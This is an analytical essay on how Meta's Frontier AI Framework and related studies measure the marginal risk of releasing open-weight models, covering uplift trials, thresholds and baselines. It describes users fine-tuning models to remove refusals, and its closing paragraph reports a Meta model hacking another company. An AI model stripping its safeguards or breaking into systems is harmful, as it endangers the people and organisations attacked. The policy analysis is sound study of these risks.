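# Meta's Frontier AI Framework and the marginal-risk argument for releasing open-weight models

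## What marginal risk means and how it is measured

Marginal risk is the risk that releasing an AI model adds to what people could already do without it. Researchers and officials took up the term in 2024, while debating whether companies should publish powerful models for anyone to download. In February 2025 Meta, the company behind Facebook and the Llama models, made the idea central to its Frontier AI Framework, which sets out when it may release a model. How strict such a rule is depends on what is counted as already possible without the model.

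### Open weights and why a release is final

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A model is closed if a company keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers use the model through a website or programming interface. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Many people call Llama open source, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes it only as open-weight, because Meta attaches a restrictive licence and does not publish the training code.

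A developer cannot take a published model back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but other copies stay on private disks and people can share them. Even Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, fits on a USB stick, according to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-backed review. If a closed model turns out to help criminals, its owner can tighten the filters, close accounts or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the developer does not see what people do with the old one. Users can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples, until it stops refusing harmful requests. The developer therefore has to judge the danger before release, taking into account how others might alter the model.

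Keeping all models closed would also mean losing the benefits of open weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traces those benefits to much the same properties that make open models hard to control. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and scientists can repeat an experiment because no company can retire the model they used.

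### A subtraction with a disputed second term

In its simplest form the definition is a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without the release

Absolute risk is the total risk that exists once the model is released, regardless of how much of it the model caused. Marginal risk is that total minus the risk that would exist without the release. Disputes are mostly about the risk without the release, because analysts can make different assumptions about which tools and conditions would exist in that case. The tools and conditions they assume form the baseline.

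In a hypothetical example, an attacker succeeds at some harmful task 10% of the time with search engines and textbooks, 25% with the open-weight models that other companies have already published, and 28% with the new model.

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Success with it | What the model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and textbooks | 10% | 28% | 18 points |
| The same, plus existing open-weight models | 25% | 28% | 3 points |

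The absolute figure is 28% on both lines. The first line uses a fixed baseline, set at a single date or state of technology, here the world without general-purpose AI. New model releases don't change it. The second uses a moving baseline, which covers whatever is available at the time of release, including other AI models, and rises as those models improve.

Both subtractions are correct. The 18 points are the total improvement in the attacker's odds from AI, and the 3 points are the change this release would make if everyone else's models stayed online. A developer who looks only at the 3 points can approve a long series of small increases. If it looks only at the 18, it may withhold a model because of help that attackers can get elsewhere.

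Risk also depends on how many people try, how much damage a success does, and how well defenders respond. A release can change these while barely changing the odds that a single attempt succeeds. If the new model ran on a laptop where the older ones needed a rack of expensive chips, many more people might try, and the 3 points would understate the added risk.

### The six steps of Kapoor and Bommasani

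Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 that included Joelle Pineau of Meta, turned the subtraction into a procedure. They borrowed it from threat modelling in computer security, and they meant analysts to run it separately for each kind of misuse:

1. **Threat identification.** Name the misuse, how it would happen, who would attempt it and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency work differently.
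2. **Existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm people face without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** Establish what already holds the harm down, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Given that background, find out what open models add. A model that repeats what Wikipedia has on a pathogen duplicates a risk.
5. **Ease of defending against new risks.** Ask whether defenders can adapt, perhaps with the help of the same models.
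6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State them, including any forecast of how capabilities will grow or costs will fall.

The subtraction happens in the fourth step, which does not prescribe a single baseline. An analyst may compare the release with the world as it stands or with a hypothetical alternative, such as offering the same model only through a programming interface. The second comparison favors closed models less than it seems to, because users get around their safeguards too.

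The group checked seven earlier studies of misuse, ranging from phishing to biological weapons, against this list and found six incomplete. It argued that these studies did not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk to society, but was careful not to call them wrong. A lack of evidence for an increase does not show that there was none, and the group concluded overall that research could not yet characterise the marginal risk either way.

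They also worked through two cases themselves, with opposite results. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws, because attackers had owned tools for this for years and defenders could use the new models too. This judgement applied to the models of early 2024 and rested on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. They found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a consumer device, and they saw no good defence coming. Marginal analysis therefore does not always favour release. They also did not offer it as a complete rule for release decisions, because it cannot weigh risks against benefits or account for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

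### How the term became official

The US government adopted the idea within months. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a report on open weights that a presidential order had required. The agency counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with widely available weights than with closed ones, exceeded the risk already posed by less advanced AI models and non-AI technology such as search engines, and went beyond the risk from open weights already in circulation.

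The third condition produces a moving baseline, and in the invented example it leaves 3 of the 18 points. Meta's own comment to NTIA asked for a comparison with earlier technologies and closed models but did not mention other companies' open models. NTIA included them because a restriction works best on weights that nobody has released yet. It also cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

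NTIA (2024) acknowledged that most research examines models that are already out. This research gives a baseline for the next release but cannot assess that release in advance, so proof that a restriction was justified might come only after the model was released. The agency nevertheless presented its recommendations as support for open models, along with a call for active monitoring of the powerful ones.

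In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right measure for open releases. It added that a company or regulator must first decide how much risk it will tolerate, then compare the marginal risk with that stable threshold.

There was agreement on the measure but not on the baseline. The 2025 edition's definition gave existing non-AI technology as its example, though the main text also mentioned closed models. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the increase beyond what "existing models or other technologies" already pose. An official who read only these two definitions could attribute 18 points of marginal risk to the invented model under the 2025 definition and 3 under the 2026 one.

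Measurement of marginal risk has lagged behind discussion of it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) includes among its unresolved questions how much risk open-weight models add over closed ones.

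### Measuring uplift with people: the Llama 3 studies

Uplift is how much using a model improves a person's ability to carry out a harmful task. In a typical uplift study, researchers let one group use an AI model, give a control group only the internet, set both the same task and compare the results. The control group's resources are the baseline. Organizations use the term differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that RAND, a research institute, applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, while OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next.

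Early studies in biology show how much the control group matters. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) compares them. One study, which had a handful of undergraduates and no internet-only group, pointed to potential uplift. The studies with an internet-only group, including a RAND exercise with 45 participants, found no statistically significant uplift.

Meta followed the second design in two studies described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In the first, 62 volunteers from inside the company, half of them experts and half novices, attempted a simulated cyberattack with the open internet and no language model. They then attempted a different attack of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3 405B. Neither experts nor novices completed significantly more phases of the attack with the model. Since everyone used the model second, practice could have inflated its apparent benefit,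 which makes the null result somewhat more convincing. But an undetected difference in difficulty between the two attacks could have hidden a benefit.

In the second study, teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal scientific training and others had a moderate amount. The control teams used only the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3, equipped with web search, a library of hundreds of scientific papers and the ability to run code. Specialists scored the plans on accuracy, detail, and the chances of avoiding detection and succeeding. The researchers again found no significant uplift, either overall or by model size and type of weapon, and concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of adding to the danger of such attacks.

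That conclusion covers planning on paper with a mid-2024 model. Meta mentions an analysis to ensure the sample was large enough but reports neither the number of teams nor their scores, so readers cannot tell how large an effect the study could have missed. Meta used the fixed baseline, so it was looking for the equivalent of the example's gap between 10% and 28%. No group worked with the open models that other companies had already released.

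### Measuring against other models: the gpt-oss study

OpenAI made a different comparison in August 2025, before publishing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested models instead of volunteers on biology and hacking. They raised the harmful capabilities of gpt-oss as far as they could, to approximate what a skilled and well-funded adversary might do after downloading it. Then they compared its scores with those of three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's own closed model o3. They gave more weight to the change relative to existing technology than OpenAI had for earlier models, because nobody can do much about an open-weight model after release.

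On four external biology tests from the non-profit SecureBio, the altered gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing, and roughly level with o3. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the others. It did not beat o3 on any hacking test, and in the hardest exercises, which imitate whole computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss without browsing. Wallace and colleagues called the added risk over existing open models minimal, and the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

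The study tried to measure the gap between 25% and 28%, using test scores as a proxy for an attacker's success. The researchers strengthened only their own model, so they probably overstated its lead over the rivals, which errs on the side of caution. It is harder to tell which way other weaknesses skew the results. Some of the tests had margins of error several points wide, about the size of the lead over DeepSeek, and a team with better data or tools might have gotten higher scores from gpt-oss. The researchers also advised developers to weigh absolute risk alongside marginal risk.

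### What newer trials do to the internet-only baseline

Not all comparisons with the internet alone have been reassuring. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) on eight sets of computer-based problems. The novices with language models also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores.

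*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found almost no gain in a real laboratory. The study followed 153 novices for eight weeks as they attempted a sequence of tasks that models the production of a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2% (four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% (five people) of those without. The group with language models did get further through the intermediate steps, and their success rate on a typical task was estimated to be about 1.4 times as high. The interval for that pooled estimate was 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with either a slight hindrance or a large benefit. Both studies used an internet-only control group, so the baseline cannot explain why their results differ so much. The difference probably comes from the tasks, because answering a hard question on a screen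 takes different skills from keeping cells alive in a dish.

Researchers who want a baseline without general-purpose AI now have to create it by keeping the control group from using AI, which is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, lists two problems for uplift studies: search engines now have AI built in, and participants can open a chatbot at home. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the control group's laptops and on the network, but 4 of the group's 76 members still reported occasional help from AI.

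## How the February 2025 framework decides what may be released

Meta and 15 other companies promised in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) to set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish them before the next AI summit, in Paris. Meta wrote its Frontier AI Framework to meet those commitments and released it on 3 February 2025, about a week before the Paris summit.

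The wording discussed below comes from version 1.1 of the framework, which Meta issued later, so small details may differ from the February text. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), part of the non-profit Future of Life Institute's grading of AI companies, dates version 1.1 to 14 July 2025.

### From a feared outcome to a decision

Meta (2025) starts from harms, whereas many safety frameworks start from a capability, such as expert knowledge of biology, and set a limit on it. Meta's framework lists six catastrophic outcomes, which it describes as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. Three are in cybersecurity: automated break-ins at well-defended companies, automated exploitation of serious undiscovered software flaws, and fraud on a scale that does widespread economic damage. The other three concern chemical and biological weapons and differ in how destructive the weapon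 is and how skilled its makers are.

An outcome must meet four criteria to get on the list. Meta must be able to trace a plausible causal path to it and simulate at least part of that path. The harm must be catastrophic. Its effects must be immediate, or inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that nobody can currently bring it about at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill, using existing tools and resources.

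For each outcome, Meta writes one or more threat scenarios, which describe an essential part of how the harm would happen. In one of them, an AI system breaks into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish, for much less than criminals charge for the same service. Meta then identifies the enabling capabilities, the skills a model would need to carry out the scenario. For the break-in, Meta's example is solving complex hacking puzzles as reliably as a professional.

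Testing starts on an early version of the model. Evaluators first run what Meta calls an "absence validation test", which checks whether the model has all the enabling capabilities for a scenario. If it lacks any of them, training continues and Meta keeps monitoring the model. If it has them all, evaluators run further tests to see whether it could execute the scenario itself. They try to give the model the tools and supporting software that a real attacker could obtain, and they may allow for the attacker's budget, computing power and laboratory access. They typically repeat the tests as training nears its end.

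Meta then applies mitigations, which might include further training of the model, filters against misuse, blocks on particular countries or a staged release. Reviewers assess the remaining risk. A leadership team then asks for more testing, demands more mitigations or approves the release.

Outside assessors disagree about how firm this last step is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study for the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' documents and gave Meta 75% for its protocol for deciding whether to proceed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found Meta's decision-making authority unclear. Both judgements are fair, since Meta sets out the steps but does not say who sits on the leadership team.

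### The three thresholds

Meta assigns each frontier model to one of three levels. There is no "low" level, so even a harmless model counts as moderate.

| Threshold | Test | Consequence | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model "would uniquely enable the execution of at least one of the threat scenarios", and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment context | Stop development | A small number of experts |
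| High | The model provides "significant uplift towards execution of a threat scenario" but does not enable execution of any | Do not release | A core research team |
| Moderate | The model "would not provide significant uplift towards execution of a threat scenario" | Release | Depends on the release strategy |

Mitigations can move a model down. A high model becomes releasable once Meta has reduced its risk to moderate.

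Meta can also reclassify a critical model as high without making it any safer. Because a threat scenario covers only part of the route to a catastrophe, Meta pauses development and looks for other barriers. Suppose a model can supply all the knowledge needed for a weapon, but experts find that the people in the scenario still couldn't produce it. Meta would then add production to the framework as a new threat scenario, run its assessments again and could reclassify the model as high. If the experts find no other barrier, development stays paused until Meta has adequate mitigations. Reclassification as high lets Meta resume training but does not by itself permit release.

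Meta can also avoid the critical level by changing how it plans to deploy a model, because the framework assesses risk "in the proposed deployment context". A model that would be critical with open weights might not be if Meta proposed to keep it on its own servers, behind filters. This is reasonable, because a company keeps much more control over a hosted model. It also means Meta may seldom have to stop development, since it can usually propose a narrower deployment. Even the security rules for critical models apply only as far as they are technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

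### Where other systems enter the test

Meta compares its model with other systems before any testing begins, because the framework covers only frontier AI. Section 1.1 defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, as the Seoul commitments do. The appendix definition uses only "exceed", so a new Llama that matched the best rival without exceeding it would be covered under section 1.1 but not under the appendix.

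Meta then picks a reference class, a set of comparable models made by Meta and other companies. It uses the class to track the new model's progress and decide which evaluations to run. It also considers the safeguards on existing models in the class when choosing mitigations. If Meta expects the model to go well beyond the current frontier, it looks for new threats in advance.

The net-new criterion involves other AI systems more directly, since it refers to "existing tools and resources" without excluding AI models. Once a rival publishes a model that makes an outcome achievable, that outcome arguably no longer qualifies for the list. Meta would not automatically remove it, but reserves the right to remove outcomes that no longer meet the criteria.

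The comparison is strictest at the critical threshold. According to the appendix, a model meets it if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". A model therefore does not meet the threshold if the scenario would still occur by other means, including through the use of another company's model.

The high threshold is also relative to what other AI models can do. Its wording, "significant uplift", does not mention rivals, but the appendix defines uplift studies as comparisons with a control group that has textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". The baseline therefore rises as those models improve. In the Llama 3 studies of 2024, Meta's control groups had only the internet. The definition leaves some room for interpretation, because it applies to uplift studies and Meta can also judge uplift from other evidence.

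Other companies make similar comparisons. GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon alongside Meta. Meta's wording builds the comparison into the threshold itself, whereas Google DeepMind makes it later. In the September 2025 version of its framework, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind measures uplift for its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI. It considers other companies' models only when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough for deployment. A rival's release can therefore make Google DeepMind more willing to deploy a model, but it cannot change whether the model has crossed a misuse threshold.

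### One model, before and after a rival's release

Suppose Meta has trained a model that can execute one of the threat scenarios from start to finish, and no other available system can. Meta wants to publish the weights but knows of no safeguard that would still work after people download them. It assesses the model in March. In June a rival publishes an equally capable open-weight model, and Meta reassesses its own, which has not changed.

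| Question | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Is the outcome net new? | Yes | Probably not, if the rival's model is an existing tool |
| Would Meta's model uniquely enable the scenario? | Yes | No, because attackers could use the rival's |
| Does it give significant uplift over existing AI models? | Yes | No, because the control group would have the rival's |
| Result | Critical: stop development | Moderate: release |

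The model goes from the strictest level to the most lenient, skipping high. A model that gave attackers a lot of help but could not complete the scenario would go from high to moderate. In both cases, the rival's decision has changed what Meta may do. Stelling and colleagues cite "uniquely enable" as one of several relative standards that fall when one developer lowers its own. They also report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replied that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

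The case also shows a flaw in the framework's reasoning. Meta argues that if its model does not uniquely enable a scenario, nobody can use the model to bring about the catastrophe, because an essential part of the route "is still a barrier". That is true if the model is too weak to execute the scenario, but not in June, when Meta's model fails the uniqueness test only because another model can do the same thing. An attacker could then get past the barrier with either model.

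Meta might not read its own text this way. The appendix also describes a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor in a given outcome". If an attacker used Meta's model, that model might well be the controlling factor in the attack, even though the rival's model would have worked too. But the appendix then explains the critical threshold in terms of whether the scenario would occur without the model, which favours the lenient answer.

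If Meta instead measured uplift against the internet alone, the June model would not fit any of the three levels. It would not be critical because other models can also enable the scenario, it would not be high because that level excludes models that enable execution of a scenario, and it would not be moderate because its uplift over the internet is large. The table of thresholds covers such a model only if the control group already has the other models that can enable the scenario.

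Now suppose the rival had kept its model closed. Attackers using it would face filters and account bans that Meta's open version would lack. Closed models are existing AI models on any ordinary reading, so Meta could still call its own model non-unique. But Meta also promises to assess risk in the context of the planned release, and on that basis it could conclude that publishing the weights adds a great deal of risk. NTIA's definition explicitly requires a comparison with closed weights, but Meta's text does not settle whether one is required.

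The framework also doesn't set a rule for when a rival's release justifies a second assessment. Meta says only that it may reassess certain models after revising the framework. A moderate rating permits release but doesn't require it, so the leadership team could still hold back the June model.

### The comparison in use: Code World Model

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) applies the test to a real release. Code World Model is a 32-billion-weight model that writes and analyses software. The report is from May 2026 but uses the outcomes and thresholds of the 2025 framework. Meta's team used three open-weight models as the baseline: Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick. The team concluded that publishing Code World Model was unlikely to meaningfully raise cyber, chemical or biological risks "beyond the current ecosystem baseline".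 It rated the model's risk as moderate and released the weights.

The hacking results would have supported a moderate rating without any comparison to other models. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 puzzles from professional-level competitions, against 7, 10 and 11 for the others, and none of the four took full control of any of ten practice machines. The biology assessment relied more on comparison. Because the model scored at or below the level of the other three, the team inferred that release was unlikely to add risk. That reasoning would apply equally if all four models were dangerous.

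Meta counted Llama 4 Maverick, one of its own earlier releases, as part of what attackers already had, so each model it publishes can raise the baseline for the next. Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, the team did not retrain the new model to bring out harmful abilities, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is optimistic, because anyone with the necessary skill can retrain the released model and share the result.

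### Disputes over the wording

Within days of the framework's publication, the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, commended Meta in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) for keeping its promise and for conceding that some models may be too dangerous to release. The Center also asked what "uniquely" meant, and whether a model would still count if another model or a small group of human experts could do the same.

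The appendix partly clarifies when a model uniquely enables a threat scenario. It probably does not if another model can provide the same help. The existence of human experts who could carry out the scenario unaided does not necessarily rule out uniqueness, because several scenarios specify who the attackers are. If the attackers have little training, the scenario may be out of their reach without the model, even if trained scientists could manage it.

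The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model crosses a threshold only if it has all the enabling capabilities, so one that helps with a single important step could stay below it. This objection is sound for the critical level but weaker for the high level, which a model can reach by significantly improving performance on key tasks, even if it cannot do everything. However, Meta uses the first round of tests to decide which models need closer study, so a model that lacks one capability may never get the uplift study that would show how much it helps with the rest.

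The cyber outcomes set a high threshold. The break-in scenario requires a fully automated attack on a fully patched network with state-of-the-art protection. A model that could take over only ordinary, badly maintained networks would not meet that description, although many organisations run such networks. Meta can reply that the framework is meant only for catastrophes and that the company assesses lesser harms elsewhere. Yet the framework's 2026 successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, refers to security that is typical for the kind of network under attack.

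The Future of Life Institute likewise judged the trigger for mitigation too high, but credited Meta with being the only one of the eight companies it graded to set outcome-based thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) also supports that design. It argues that testing how far a model would help someone achieve a defined threat scenario links the model to actual harm, and that developers can derive graded thresholds from the results.

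Meta's list of mitigations is short, and most of it suits hosted models better than open ones. Filters, country blocks and trained refusals become much less effective once people run the weights themselves, and a staged release only delays wider access. If Meta applied its rule strictly, it could hardly ever reduce a model's risk from high to moderate while publishing the weights. In practice, the high-risk threshold would then require such a model to stay closed, a stronger commitment than the list of mitigations suggests.

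The boundary between high and critical risk is also unclear. Meta defines whether an attack is new partly by its cost and by who can carry it out. If a model cuts the cost of an attack that a group can already carry out from $1 million to $100,000, that looks like significant uplift, which would make the model high risk. But the attack was impossible on a budget of $100,000 before, so the model also uniquely enables the cheaper version, which would make it critical. By this reasoning, almost any model that makes an attack much cheaper could count as critical.

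Meta can avoid this result by fixing the cost and the attacker in each scenario beforehand, so that only a model that meets the written description is critical. But some of the descriptions are vague. The break-in has to cost "significantly less" than the black-market price, and Meta withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios for security reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot check where Meta separates high risk from critical risk. This matters more for development than for release, because Meta would withhold the model at either level.

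The framework also gives no number for "significant". In a footnote, Meta concedes that evaluation science cannot yet provide "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift". Experts judge whether uplift is significant through the company's governance process, and senior decision-makers approve the final assessment. Meta concedes the same about the enabling capabilities. Meta is not unusual in this, since Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. But the lack of a number has larger consequences for a company that publishes weights, because it cannot recall them after release.

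Below the critical threshold, Meta also weighs the benefits of release, which marginal-risk analysis alone does not cover. *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, which Meta published to announce the framework, lists free access to expensive technology, competition and American leadership among the benefits of open release. Meta acknowledges in the framework that such benefits are hard to quantify and that weighing them is partly subjective.

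Read literally, the framework has Meta weigh benefits when deciding how to release any model below the critical threshold, including high-risk models. Elsewhere, it rules out releasing high-risk models externally. The two passages are compatible if benefits affect only the choice of mitigations and the treatment of moderate-risk models, but Meta does not state that limit.

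## The case for judging releases by what they add, and the objection that total risk can still be high

Meta's leaders have argued for the thinking behind the framework's rule in letters, interviews and an essay published between 2024 and 2026. Their case has three premises: harm should count only if people could not already cause it, other developers will release similar models anyway, and wide access to AI makes society safer.

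### Counting only harm beyond what people can already do

In his July 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pointed out that models learn from information already on the internet. He proposed that any discussion of harm should start by asking whether a model helps people do more damage than they could with a quick Google search.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made the same comparison in a January 2024 interview with TIME. He cited a RAND study that, as he described it, found that the models of the time did not make it easier to come up with recipes for biological weapons. He said that models repeat what is in their public training data, "which means you can get it from Google". On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he added that even someone with full instructions for a weapon would lack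 the practical skill to build it, just as 50 experienced engineers with precise instructions would still blow up a dozen rocket engines before one worked.

LeCun was talking about the models of early 2024 and told TIME that "future systems are a different story". His argument about practical skill has held up better than his comparison with Google. In the 2026 trials described earlier, language models helped novices far more with biology problems on a screen than with work in a laboratory.

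Both men compared AI with search engines. That baseline is stricter than the 2025 framework's, which also includes other companies' models. The 2024 argument therefore can't justify the 2025 rule without a further premise about other developers.

LeCun also called the idea that AI threatens human existence "preposterous", because he thinks intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate and people will set the systems' goals. The comparison with Google does not help here, because a search engine cannot pursue a goal on its own, so the baseline for this risk without AI is zero. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 after twelve years to found a startup, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. He seems not to have changed his mind. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) summarises his 2026 keynote at a United Nations event as arguing that fears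 about AI are overblown.

The objection to counting only added harm is that the total risk can still be high when a release adds little to it. NTIA made a similar point when it cautioned about equally unsafe systems. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that someone carries out a catastrophic attack with existing tools, and a new release would raise it to 20.5%. The release would add only half a percentage point, but the total risk would still be unacceptably high.

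A defender of marginal risk can reply that withholding the model would leave the chance at 20%, and that it's only fair to judge a decision by what it changes. This reply is sound for the choice between releasing and withholding, but the added half a percentage point may still be unacceptable. If the attack would kill a million people, that increase amounts to 5,000 expected deaths a year. The developer has to weigh those deaths against the benefits of release, even though half a point is small next to 20. The high total also matters for other decisions, such as how much to spend on defences.

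Such a small increase would also be almost impossible to detect. If 20% of participants in an uplift study succeeded without the model and 20.5% with it, researchers would need about 100,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual significance level. The laboratory trial had 153 participants in total. A study could therefore find no significant uplift even if the model caused an increase that would matter a great deal if the harm were catastrophic.

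### Other developers will release similar models anyway

Zuckerberg's version of this premise is mostly about competition between countries. In the 2024 letter, he argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because rivals are good at espionage and a model fits on a thumb drive. In an August 2026 essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote that competitors copy innovations within months, and that a policy that delays American releases by even a month could let foreign models race ahead.

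Open-weight models follow closed ones quickly. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

The gap in cybersecurity is wider. The research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch's range overlaps with AISI's, so the two estimates do not show that the gap has widened again since the summer.

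These figures support a weaker claim than "the release makes no difference". If Meta published a model as capable as the best closed models, and another developer would have published an equal one 93 days later, Meta's release would give attackers 93 extra days with such a model. Suppose the model's availability adds 2 percentage points a year to the chance of a major attack. The early release would then add about half a point (2 × 93/365). With a lag of six and a half months, it would add about 1.1 points. Defenders would also have less time to repair their systems before attackers got the model.

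The calculation assumes the other developer would have kept to the same schedule whatever Meta did. Zuckerberg's own essay gives reason to doubt this. He defends distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, and describes learning from other models as central to how open-source AI works. If rivals learn from Meta's models, Meta's releases help them develop their own models sooner. Some of the competition Meta cites as a reason to release would then result from its earlier releases.

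A larger problem arises if every developer reasons this way, because each release becomes an excuse for the next. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) uses the term "risk creep" for the growth in total risk when many models each add a little but none crosses a threshold for new risk. The Forum also warned that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone else. Meta is a member of the Forum, an industry body, so opponents of open weights are not the only ones raising this concern.

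In a hypothetical example of how total risk can become high, the risk of a catastrophe starts at 1%, each new release multiplies it by 1.2, and developers have agreed to stop if a release would raise it to at least 1.5 times the baseline.

| Release | Risk afterwards | Compared with the moving baseline | Compared with the fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 2nd | 1.44% | 1.2 times | 1.44 times |
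| 3rd | 1.73% | 1.2 times | 1.73 times: stop |
| 8th, if nobody stops | 4.30% | 1.2 times | 4.3 times |

The alarm never sounds with a moving baseline, because each developer compares its model with a world that already contains the previous model. After eight releases, the risk reaches about 4.3%. If the baseline is fixed, the third release sets off the alarm, and the risk stays at 1.44% as long as everyone obeys the alarm.

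All eight models could come from one company, because a developer can count its own earlier releases in the baseline, as Meta did with Code World Model. Meta could fix this part of the problem by leaving its own models out of the baseline.

Part of the problem in the example comes from measuring added risk as a ratio. The first release adds 0.2 percentage points and the eighth adds 0.72, yet both count as a 20% increase. A rule against adding more than half a percentage point at a time would stop the seventh release, even with a moving baseline, but would still allow a long series of smaller additions.

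Defenders of the moving baseline have two good replies. The first is that if all eight models gave attackers the same help, only the earliest would add any risk, and the risk would stay at 1.2%. Risk accumulates only if each model makes attacks easier or more common than the last, which is plausible while open-weight models keep improving but is not true of every release.

The other reply is that one careful company cannot keep total risk under the limit by itself. Suppose the developer responsible for the fourth and eighth releases withholds both because of the fixed baseline, while other developers keep releasing models. The risk still reaches 2.99%, almost twice the agreed limit. The developer has prevented 1.3 percentage points of risk, which is worthwhile, but has also given up the benefits of two releases. The Forum therefore doubts that developers can keep to a fixed baseline without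 industry-wide or international standards. This is a strong argument for common standards, but it does not make the total risk more acceptable.

### Wide access as a safeguard

If open release makes society safer overall, a developer has a reason to publish even a model that gives attackers new abilities. LeCun made this argument to TIME in 2024. He predicted that in a contest of "my good AI against your bad AI", the good side would win by progressing faster. In his letter that July, Zuckerberg added that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can keep criminals in check because they have more computing power.

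By August 2026 Zuckerberg's case had come to centre on a balance of power, which *The Future is for Everyone* calls "the foundation of safety". He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent hacking system, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to repair their systems and all would be more secure. As evidence he cited widely used open-source software, which many people inspect and repair, and Hugging Face's use of open models to patch flaws during a recent security incident. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discuss.

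Zuckerberg had sounded more cautious a year earlier. In Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The 2026 essay keeps some of that caution, promising to open only "some" models and giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. But on biological and chemical weapons, he now proposes to adjust the strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". A change at that point would affect only future releases, because published weights cannot be recalled.

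The essay came days after a Meta model had hacked another company, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). The incident shows that harm can come from a developer's own system as well as from criminals who download a model, though one incident does not refute an argument about the long run.

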